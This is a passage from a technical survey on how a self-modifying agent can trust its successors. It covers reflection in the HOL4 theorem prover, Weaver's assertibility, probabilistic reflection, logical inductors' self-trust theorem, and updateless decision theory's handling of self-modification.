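Fallenstein presented a third way to limit trust, based on work with Paul Christiano. It uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which is sound but proves only that the next one is consistent. This is enough when the agent's goal is to prevent something. Suppose the agent's surroundings behave like a program whose steps can be calculated in the successor's theory, and that theory proves that no parcel will ever go missing. If a parcel did go missing on day 50, the theory could also prove this by calculating the first 50 days, and so would be inconsistent. An agent that knows only that the theory is consistent can therefore trust its proof that no parcel will go missing. Consistency is not enough when the goal is to make something happen, such as getting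 somebody to press a button. If nobody ever presses it, no finite calculation shows this, so a consistent theory may wrongly prove that somebody will, and the agent can't rely on such a proof.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented a version of this idea in software. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which the proof-checking program HOL4 uses. Given a statement φ, their code makes HOL4 prove "if φ has a proof in HOL, then φ".

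HOL cannot prove this for all its statements unaided, so they kept two copies of the logic apart. The statements and proofs of "inner HOL" are data, and "outer HOL" is the logic in which HOL4 reasons about them. The method has three parts:

1. An earlier theorem by Kumar and his collaborators establishes that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms.
2. There has to be such a model. Fallenstein and Kumar obtained one by assuming that one of the infinite numbers called strongly inaccessible cardinals exists. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Kumar had already derived a model of HOL from a model of set theory, and the new work derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.
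3. The inner copy of φ must mean the same in that model as φ does outside. The software breaks φ into its smallest parts, proves that each has the same meaning in both places, and combines these proofs into one for the whole statement.

If φ has a proof in inner HOL, it is true in the model, and therefore φ holds. The software can produce a theorem stating this implication even for a false φ, in which case the theorem implies that φ has no proof in inner HOL. The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

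Fallenstein and Kumar illustrated the connection to self-modification with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If every version has to keep the same replacement mechanism, the designers need to establish only once that its proofs are reliable. If a new version may change the mechanism, they need a principle they can apply repeatedly. The basic principle can't be applied repeatedly because outer HOL assumes a large cardinal that proofs in inner HOL can't assume. If n + 1 of these cardinals exist, proofs that assume n of them are reliable, so each approval uses up a cardinal, just as the descending theories used up a level.

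Their solution, model polymorphism, ties the number of cardinals to the number of updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t of these cardinals, one inside another, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Before the system installs v, it demands a proof in inner HOL of

for all t, C(t) → Safe(t, v)

Fallenstein and Kumar's software then establishes in outer HOL that, if this proof exists,

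for all t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

Suppose the designers want the original system, v₀, to be safe for 3 updates, and that 3 cardinals exist. They have checked v₀, so they only need every version v that it might install to be safe for the remaining 2. The second formula, with t = 2, gives them this. The same argument works for any number of updates, so v₀ meets the standard it sets for its successors, and a successor can keep the same standard.

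Here t serves the same role as κ, but it has a clear meaning and the formulas cover all its values at once. However, the designers have to assume C(t) for every t. They can justify this by assuming the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinite number that often appears in set theory.

Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system or any other agent. They left for future work a self-modifying system that verifies itself and a version of HOL that could extend itself. The theorem prover Milawa already lets a user replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the new checker proves nothing the old one could not. The replacement can therefore be faster but not stronger. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to require instead a proof that everything the new checker proves is true, which would allow a stronger one. The practical gain from faster checkers is uncertain. In a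 1995 review of such methods, John Harrison found significant speed-ups in some cases, but no evidence that they had made an otherwise infeasible technique feasible.

### Assertible instead of provable

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with an easier problem than approving a successor. A machine has an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved a certain route is safe. From this report, the machine can conclude only that a proof exists, not that the route is safe. To conclude that the route is safe, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. The same difficulty arises without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that some statement φ is provable, but the proof of φ is too long to write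 out.

Weaver showed that it isn't enough to let the machine act on □φ ("φ has a proof") whenever it may act on φ. The machine might prove that A(n) has a proof for every n without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". Or it might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either half. Ignoring the □ symbols would be unsafe, because Peano arithmetic proves that if its consistency has a proof, then so does 0 = 1. Without the two □ symbols, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

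Weaver instead added a predicate for statements that are "assertible", meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. If ■φ means that φ is assertible, the main rules are:

- **Capture:** φ → ■φ.
- **Combination:** from ■φ and ■(φ → θ), infer ■θ. If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible too.
- **The jump axiom:** all the other axioms are assertible.

The system leaves out ■φ → φ because accepting this rule would mean accepting every proof as sound, including proofs that use the rule itself. It also does not assume "φ or not φ" for statements about assertibility, since that would lead to ■(0 = 1).

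With these rules, the system can prove that every statement provable in it is assertible (□φ → ■φ), because the axioms are assertible and each inference from assertible statements yields another. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is ■φ rather than φ. Weaver then let the machine act on ■φ whenever it may act on φ. If the assistant has a proof that the route is safe, "the route is safe" is assertible, and the machine can set off without checking the proof. The rule also covers harder cases such as "φ or □φ", from which the machine derives "φ or ■φ" and then, by capture, ■φ.

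Acting on ■φ is reasonable only if false statements aren't assertible. Weaver proved that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound and φ is a false arithmetical statement, the system never proves ■φ, ■■φ or any longer string of ■s followed by φ. Consistency alone is not enough, because a consistent theory can have the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". With that axiom, the system proves ■(0 = 1), and the machine may then do anything.

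A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the first agent has to vouch for all its judgements in advance. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. Weaver suggested that for a self-modifying agent, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

For successors that do act, Weaver introduced constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. Let ■ᵏ stand for k copies of ■ in a row. The first agent may take an action if it proves that the action leads to ■ᵏG with k = κ₁, where G is the goal. The second agent follows the same rule with k = κ₂. The first approves the second like this:

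1. From the second agent's code, the first proves that it acts only with a proof that its action leads to ■ᵏG, where k = κ₂.
2. Whatever has a proof is assertible, so it is assertible that the action leads to ■ᵏG.
3. The first agent also knows that the second will take some action. By capture, it is assertible that it takes that action.
4. Combining these gives ■■ᵏG, which has κ₂ + 1 copies of ■. This number is κ₁, so the first agent may build the second.

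The agents all use the same system and can continue the series indefinitely. Weaver regarded their rules as effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values, even though the rule seems to get stricter for later agents. Ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0, but not the whole list, since they can't go down by 1 forever. Weaver admitted that this solution is nonstandard and thought the problem as posed was unlikely to have a standard one.

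The button example shows a weakness in this solution. If each agent only builds the next one, nobody presses the button, yet the four steps work every time because building an agent counts as taking an action. Weaver's guarantee about false statements doesn't prevent this, because it covers any definite number of copies of ■, and κ₁ has no definite value.

### Knowledge without positive introspection

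Ahrenbach changed the rules that lead to Löb's theorem instead of adding a new predicate. In his logics, Kφ means that an agent knows φ, and Bφ means that it believes φ. Logics of this kind usually include positive introspection, the rule that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ, and likewise for belief. The knowledge version, Kφ → KKφ, corresponds to the derivability condition D3. Ahrenbach's two logics, LSED-R and LSED-S, omit both versions.

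In both logics, an agent knows only true statements, believes whatever it knows and never believes a contradiction. LSED-R adds "reasonable belief", under which an agent that believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. LSED-S has a weaker rule, "supported belief", under which an agent that believes φ doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejected a stronger rule, that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because this would bring back positive introspection for belief. He constructed an example in which the other rules hold and Löb's theorem fails for belief.

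Ahrenbach did not apply the logics to successors, but for a successor that acts only on what it knows, approval would be easy. If the successor knows that b achieves G, then b achieves G, because only true statements count as knowledge. However, this axiom causes a contradiction of its own when the language allows self-reference. Let ψ be equivalent to "if the agent knows ψ, then φ", as in the proof of Löb's theorem:

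1. Kψ → ψ, because whatever the agent knows is true.
2. ψ → (Kψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
3. Kψ → φ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ψ, because line 3 is what ψ is equivalent to.
5. Kψ, because in these logics an agent knows every theorem.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

Since φ can be any statement, both logics prove every statement once the language contains ψ. The proof never uses positive introspection, so leaving that rule out doesn't prevent this. Richard Montague published a closely related result in 1963.

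An agent that reads its own code or its successor's can't use the usual solution, a language without self-referential sentences. If the agent can see which program produces the successor's conclusions, "the successor knows φ" becomes an arithmetical statement about what that program will output, and arithmetic can always express a statement like ψ about a program. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a related result that an idealized machine that knows only truths and can reason about itself cannot know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which. This doesn't help a self-modifying agent, which needs to know its code in order to change it.

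A successor that acts on belief avoids the contradiction, since beliefs can be false. But then the agent can't infer that b achieves G from the successor's belief that it does. Requiring reasonable belief doesn't solve this, because it adds only that the successor doesn't believe that it doesn't know that b achieves G. So Ahrenbach's logics are either inconsistent or too weak for an agent to approve a successor, at least if agents can read code and form self-referential statements.

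### The repairs compared

The table assumes that ZF is consistent and, for the theorem prover, that the large cardinals exist.

| Repair | Strength kept | Successors approved | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless sequence with a condition on each axiom | Each theory is slightly weaker but never falls below Peano arithmetic | No limit | Proves that ZF is inconsistent and permits procrastination |
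| Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories | Each theory is sound and proves the next consistent | No limit, for goals of preventing something | Can't trust a successor's proof that something will eventually happen |
| Parametric polymorphism | Same theory throughout | No limit, for goals such as "safe for κ days" | The agent can't prove that κ > 0, and the meaning of κ is unclear |
| Model polymorphism in HOL4 | Same standard of proof for every version | No limit in principle, but nobody had built such a system by 2015 | Needs an unlimited supply of large cardinals |
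| Weaver's assertibility | Same system throughout | No limit | No ordinary numbers fit the constants, and the rule permits procrastination |
| Ahrenbach's LSED-R and LSED-S | Knowledge is true, but there is no positive introspection | None shown | Self-reference makes the logics inconsistent, and belief alone is too weak |

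## Trusting one's own later probabilities

The logical repairs still require proof but give up something else, such as true theorems or goals that require something to happen. An agent could instead ask how likely its successor is to be right. Suppose a successor takes a shortcut only when it assigns a probability of at least 0.95 to the parcel arriving on time, and its probabilities are accurate. A parcel that arrives on time has a utility of 10, so even if all the others get lost, the shortcuts have an expected utility of at least 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The agent's present code has an expected utility of 8.2, so the agent has good reason to approve the successor's shortcuts.

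The agent doesn't need the rule "if the successor concludes φ, then φ", which led to the Löbian obstacle. It accepts that up to 1 in 20 of these conclusions will be false. But it still needs a reason to treat the successor's probabilities as accurate, and it can't get one by repeating the successor's calculations.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong asked whether a version of Löb's theorem would cause the same trouble for probabilities. He replaced "φ has a proof" with "φ has a probability of at least 1 − a", where a is a number below 1. Under the resulting theorem, any system that proves "if φ has a probability of at least 1 − a, then φ" would also prove φ. Armstrong argued that the usual proof breaks down for this version, and that any reasonable system would be a counterexample to it.

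The usual proof relies on condition D3, that any statement with a proof can be proved to have one. Armstrong's version of D3 includes a small margin. If a statement has a probability of at least 0.951, the system can be almost certain that the probability is at least 0.95, but not that it is at least 0.951.

To see what the margin does, let ψ be equivalent to "if ψ has a probability of at least 0.95, then φ", and assume that the system proves "if φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ". The same steps as before now lead to "if ψ has a probability of at least 0.951, then φ". This is weaker than ψ because it doesn't cover probabilities between 0.95 and 0.951, so the system can't prove ψ and then φ. Any margin above zero leaves such a gap, though a smaller margin leaves a smaller one.

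Unlike the descending theories, the margins need not exhaust an agent's trust. If the first margin is 0.005 and each later one is half the previous one, their total stays below 0.01 however many there are.

For the counterexample, let φ be 0 = 1. The system proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that 0 ≠ 1 has a probability of at least 0.99. If it also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability of at most 0.01. It can then prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because an implication is true whenever its condition is false. If a probabilistic Löb's theorem held, the system could use this implication to prove 0 = 1.

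Armstrong's argument assumes that a consistent system with these properties exists. It also removes an obstacle to trust without giving a reason for it. The system can prove the implication for 0 = 1 because it can prove that 0 = 1 has a low probability. It has no such proof for "the shortcut is safe", and it shouldn't have one, since some statements with a probability of 0.95 are false. To rely on its successor, an agent needs a high probability that the shortcut is safe, given that the successor will think so. Demski and colleagues noted that Armstrong did not derive a positive tiling result from his observation.

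Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback. Critch's two FairBots cooperate because of a version of the theorem, and *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that results of this kind don't carry over directly to agents that rely on probabilities.

### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a formal language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences almost perfectly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

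Christiano and his co-authors used probability in place of truth. They started with a theory such as Peano arithmetic and added a symbol, P, so that sentences could mention the probabilities of sentences. They then looked for a coherent assignment of probabilities, meaning one that gives every theorem a probability of 1 and obeys the ordinary rules of probability. It also had to satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

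if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

P means the actual probability assignment when it appears outside the quotation marks, and is a symbol for that assignment when it appears inside them. If P assigns "the shortcut is safe" a probability of 0.97, it must also assign probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.96 and 0.98.

A relative of the liar sentence shows why the principle has < rather than ≤. Let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) < 0.3".

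1. If P(λ) were below 0.3, the principle would make P certain that it is below 0.3. This is what λ says, so P(λ) would be 1.
2. If P(λ) were above 0.3, P would be certain that it is above 0.3, and P(λ) would be 0.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so P(λ) must be exactly 0.3.
4. With ≤ in the principle, we could choose a = b = 0.3. P would then be certain that P(λ) is exactly 0.3, so λ would be false and P(λ) would be 0, which is another contradiction.

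With strict inequality (<), the principle requires P to assign probability 1 only to P(λ) lying in ranges such as 0.2999 to 0.3001. Within such a range, P assigns probability 0.3 to the value being below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more. An agent with these probabilities knows them to any desired precision, but not exactly.

Such an agent can't be certain that it satisfies the principle, either. One instance of the principle is "if P(λ) < 0.3, then P('P(λ) < 0.3') = 1". The agent is certain that P('P(λ) < 0.3') is below 0.31, so it believes the instance is false if P(λ) < 0.3. It gives P(λ) < 0.3 a probability of 0.3, so it gives the instance a probability of 0.7. The agent would have the same doubt about a successor that satisfied the principle.

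### Why such probabilities exist

The reflection principle is circular, because P has to describe P. Christiano and his co-authors dealt with this by letting one assignment describe another. For any coherent assignment P, let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments P′ that describe P correctly. That is, P′("a < P(φ) < b") = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. An assignment satisfies the principle if it belongs to its own set, F(P). The proof that one does has four parts:

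1. F(P) always has at least one member. If the symbol P stands for the actual numbers that P assigns, every sentence is either true or false. Giving 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones describes P correctly.
2. The average of two members of F(P) is also a member, because if both give a sentence a probability of 1, so does their average.
3. Membership survives limits. Suppose the assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and correct descriptions of them approach P′. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) from some point on. The descriptions then give "a < P(φ) < b" a probability of 1, and so does P′.
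4. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that under these conditions some P belongs to F(P).

The third part would fail with ≤, because a sequence such as 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 approaches 0.3 without ever reaching it. The sentence λ shows the effect. A solution is a value of P(λ) that also appears among the permitted values in its own row:

| P(λ) | Permitted values of P′(λ) with < | Permitted values of P′(λ) with ≤ |
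|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With <, the value 0.3 is a solution. With ≤, there is none.

The proof doesn't show how to find the assignment, and no program could compute it. A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to everything Peano arithmetic proves and 0 to everything it refutes, so a program that calculated these probabilities to within 0.1 could separate the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have shown that no program that always gives an answer can do this. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post about the result, cautions that it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing the obstacle would take a computable version of the result and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses that version.

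A reader objected in a comment that *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* does not show that the probability assignment P is definable in the original language. This matters for an agent that reasons about code, which needs P to be the output of a particular program. But if the theory could verify a program's exact outputs, it would prove or disprove "P(λ) < 0.3", where λ is a sentence equivalent to that statement. P(λ) would then be 1 or 0, but the reflection principle requires it to be 0.3.

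Even without these difficulties, the principle would not be enough for an agent to approve a cleverer successor. It describes one set of probabilities at one time, and those probabilities already reflect every theorem. Longer thought could therefore add nothing to them, even though it is the main advantage of a faster successor.

### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

An agent with limited time has two kinds of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates them with a computer whose program we know. We may not know what it will print because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know the input but not have worked out the answer, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We can settle the second kind, logical uncertainty, just by thinking.

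Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, this follows from mathematics alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An agent following the rule would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. One could suspend the rule until somebody proves the implication, but this does not settle which probability to use until then.

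Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means P_n(φ) = 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow process outputs theorems. On day n, for example, it might output everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

The traders are programs that read the prices each day and place orders to buy or sell. A trader's running time on day n can grow only polynomially with n, so it can run for longer on later days. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

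Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the background process publishes this theorem on day 20. A trader buys one share each day. Before day 20 it might lose the $9.50 it has spent, but from then on every share is certainly worth $1. By day 1,000, it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000. Its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so the market is not a logical inductor.

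Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. At least one of the statements must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. Traders can exploit the prices unless they come to reflect such relations between statements.

A sentence that refers to its own price could still cause trouble. Let χ be "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A share pays $1 if the price is 49 cents and nothing if it is 50 cents. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, no price would stop the trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys 10 shares at 49 cents and sells 10 at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between. Traders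 can thus respond to prices only with limited precision, much as the reflection principle gives an agent only approximate knowledge of its probabilities. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every such background process and gave a program that computes its prices. The program goes through a list of traders and limits how much each can lose. It combines them into one large trader, which includes more of them every day and can exploit the market if any trader on the list can. It then searches for prices at which this large trader can gain at most a tiny amount, however the open statements turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

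### Getting ahead of proof

An inductor's prices can reflect a theorem long before the background process proves it. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes years to run on large inputs, and nobody has a general proof that it only prints these numbers. For each n, running the program on n would prove the statement "for input n, it prints 0, 1 or 2". A trader can write these statements down quickly and buy shares in them whenever they are cheap. The price of the nth statement on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program needs far more than n days to finish.

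The same method gives an inductor some trust in theories. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and let f be any computable function. The price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1. The unrestricted statement of consistency keeps a price strictly between $0 and $1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it.

This result also covers stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts with Peano arithmetic can come to assign a high probability to ZFC producing no contradiction within any such length. By contrast, each agent in the descending series of theories could approve only successors with weaker theories. But as with Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories, trust in consistency is enough only when the goal is to prevent something.

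### The self-trust theorem

An agent that uses a logical inductor can compare its probabilities on day n with those it will have on a later day, f(n), which may be very far off. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, then on day 30 the agent compares its probabilities with those it will have more than a billion days later.

An agent's current probability for a statement approaches its current estimate of its later probability. If it thinks its later probability that a shortcut is safe is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, it should already use 0.6. An agent can meet this condition without having reason to trust its later probabilities, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows with an example. Suppose an agent gives a statement φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that it will later discover the truth and then believe the opposite. Its later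 probability will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The average is 0.5, which matches today's probability, but the agent would be foolish to rely on its later self.

To trust its later self, an agent should believe φ more strongly on learning that it will do so later. The simplest way to write this is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

where the bar means "given that". This simple version is too strong. Let φ be equivalent to "P_later(φ) < p". If the agent learned that P_later(φ) was above p, it would know that φ was false, so the left side would be 0. Here the agent rightly disagrees with its later self, because it has learned exactly the fact that makes φ false.

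The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues avoids this by replacing the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one. Let W be a weight that depends on the later probability. It is 0 up to p, rises in a straight line to 1 at p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. The theorem is then

E_n[1(φ) × W] ≳ p × E_n[W]

Here E_n is the agent's expectation on day n, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means the left side may fall short of the right side only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The statement φ, the threshold p and the width δ can change from day to day, as long as a fast enough program can generate them.

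Suppose φ is "the shortcut is safe", p is 0.95 and δ is 0.01. The agent considers three possible later probabilities:

| Later probability of φ | Chance of this, as seen today | Weight W | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.955 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The weights have an expected value of 0.25, so the right side is 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375. If the agent trusts each later probability, the left side is 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.955 = 0.246, which exceeds the right side. If it thought that φ would be true in only 60% of the weighted cases, the left side would be 0.15. If gaps of this size kept recurring, some trader could exploit the market.

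The agent currently assigns φ a probability of about 57%. If it conditions on later being more than 95% confident in φ, that probability rises to at least about 95%. It can make this judgment without knowing what its later self will conclude or how, which is the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires.

### From later beliefs to later choices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar result for expected values, which are closer to what an agent needs to approve an action. Suppose the main road has a known value of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent expects the shortcut to be worth 0.5, but thinks that further calculation will change this estimate to 0.9 or 0.1, each with probability one half. If it chooses now, it takes the main road and gets 0.6. If it waits, its later self will take the shortcut if the estimate rises to 0.9 and the main road if it falls to 0.1. The expected value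 of waiting is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, so the agent should let its later self decide.

This calculation assumes that both selves have the same goals, which accurate beliefs do not guarantee. A successor that wanted to destroy parcels would also benefit from knowing which roads are safe, so its probabilities could pass every test while its actions were disastrous.

The calculation also assumes that the later self is the same inductor after more days of work. The theorem does not cover a successor with different code for forming beliefs. An inductor can learn to trust another program from that program's record. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. However, their theorem about such learning applies only if all the claims are provable and a program can generate them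 within the traders' time limits. A much more powerful successor may produce claims that no trader could generate in time.

A third assumption is that the value of each road doesn't depend on the agent's choice. In general, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each action, including those it will never take. In a logical inductor, the probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an example in which these prices are 0.12 and 0.01 on day 17, because the prices don't yet reflect how the two statements are related. The ratio is 1,200%, so they capped such probabilities at 100%.

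More time may not fix this problem when ψ is "I take the bridge" and the agent's code rules the bridge out. The probability of ψ then goes to zero, and the agent never makes a delivery over the bridge that could show whether the ratio was sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether logical inductors reason well about such cases. They also stressed that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about which statements are worth thinking about.

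The self-trust theorem covers the later probability of one statement at a time, but a successor may act on everything it believes. Demski and colleagues examined this further gap in 2025. A logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements on any day, and a statement listing all those prices is far longer than any statement that has a price. The agent therefore has no meaningful probability for its complete later state of belief.

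Demski and colleagues described an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat, Bayesian logical induction, to fill this gap. It requires a market whose daily prices already obey basic rules, such as that the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $1. It keeps the market's prices for "small" statements and sets new prices for "large" statements, which the market has not yet priced. With suitable rules for the large statements, each change in the prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on an observation.

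Martín Soto suggested a further rule, under which belief in a general statement carries over to its instances, even very long ones. An agent that believes "every later version checks its cargo" should then believe that a particular version does so, even if its code is a million lines long. Demski and colleagues conjectured that rules of this kind would help them prove tiling results for a form of updateless decision theory, but they had not yet done so.

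### The long run and the next modification

All these guarantees concern what happens as n grows without limit. If a trader makes $1,000 from one terrible price on day 500 and nothing afterwards, it has not exploited the market, because its profit stops growing. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. Every theorem about it would still hold if its first million days of prices were replaced with random numbers. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that an agent judging a rewrite on one of those days would have reasonable probabilities to use.

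The theorems guarantee that the errors eventually stay below any chosen size, but they do not limit how long an agent may have to wait. No program can calculate, for every statement, a day after which its price stays within 0.1 of its final value. Such a program could be used to separate provable statements from refutable ones, just as a computable version of Christiano's probabilities could. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

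Even errors that shrink to zero can be fatal if they shrink too slowly. Suppose that, from the second modification on, the nth one has an independent chance of 1/n of ruining the agent's goals. The chance of survival after N modifications is then

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/N) = 1/N

Suppose an agent's nth modification has a 1/n risk of introducing an error, starting at n = 2, and these risks are independent. After a million modifications, the agent's chance of having avoided every error is about one in a million. If the risk falls as 1/n² instead, that chance is still about 50% by then, and it never drops below one half. Both risks approach zero, so a theorem that shows only that errors vanish doesn't distinguish the two cases.

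An inductor improves because it stays in the market after its mistakes, but an agent that installs a bad evaluator may never get to correct its next judgement. Demski and colleagues made the related point that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is by observing the results, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

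## When an expected-utility agent has no reason to modify itself

An agent can trust its later beliefs and still want to change how its later self will choose. In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described an example called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

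Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But under most decision theories, an agent updates on what it observes, so once it has seen heads, it counts only the $10 loss and refuses. It can foresee this before the toss, so it has a reason to rewrite its code to make itself pay. It expects to gain $45 by overruling its later self, even though that self would have the same goals and more information.

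Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in the same year. A UDT agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before its observations, so it pays the $10 without rewriting anything. Such an agent would presumably never need to bind its later self. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this in March 2025 because they knew of no published proof. They called their results mathematical sketches. Demski had begun the project with four students only in mid-January, according to *understanding trust overview presentations*.

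Here, one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The second agent may be the first one at a later time. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications, so each theorem has to specify which ones the first agent can make.

### Taking the modifications out of a policy

A policy π gives an action for every observation o, which includes the agent's memory. A policy-point is one observation paired with the action the policy gives for it. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they also force particular policy-points into the policy. Each self-modifying action has a lookalike that does not modify the policy. If a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the lookalike is pretending to rewire them so convincingly that no observer could tell the difference.

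Suppose the parcel agent chooses a light or heavy load for its van at the depot and later comes to a flooded bridge, where it can cross or take a detour. One option at the depot is to load lightly and edit its code to force the detour.

| Situation | Policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Load lightly and edit the code to force a detour | Load lightly and pretend to edit the code |
| Bridge | Cross | Take the detour |

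The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour as the original policy, but without any self-modification. We find it by replacing each self-modifying action with its lookalike, writing in the policy-points that the action would have forced, and repeating until no self-modification remains. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends with a single policy, which rules out edits that undo each other forever. They also assume that an edit always succeeds and installs a specific action, whatever the policy was before.

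### Two buttons and two versions of UDT

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one policy-point at a time:

π\*(o) = the action a with the highest E_p(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here π\* is the agent's actual policy, u is its utility, and the condition π\*(o) = a means roughly "I do a when I observe o". The expectation uses the agent's prior p, before any update on its observations.

Dai noticed that this version has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. It knows these rules in both rounds. Let q be the probability it assigns to its other choice being green, and suppose q doesn't depend on which button it presses now. Pressing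 green has an expected value of $10q and pressing red has an expected value of $5(1 − q), so the agent prefers green only if q is above 1/3.

If q is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. The agent presses red in both rounds and gets $5, although it could have had $10. A third button in the first round could count as green and also rewrite the agent to press green in the second round. Pressing it would guarantee $10, so the agent would strictly prefer to modify itself.

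The result depends on the prior. An agent that is sure its two choices will match compares $10 with $5 and presses green. It would also press green if the rounds looked identical, because it would choose one action for both. But believing that the choices match doesn't help when they should differ. A comment on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* describes a game in which two agents each return a number, and both prefer the first to return 1 and the second 2 rather than the reverse. UDT 1.0 fails here even though there is no tie to break, because the first agent has no obvious way to prove how much utility it would get by returning 1.

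Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, solves such problems by comparing whole policies:

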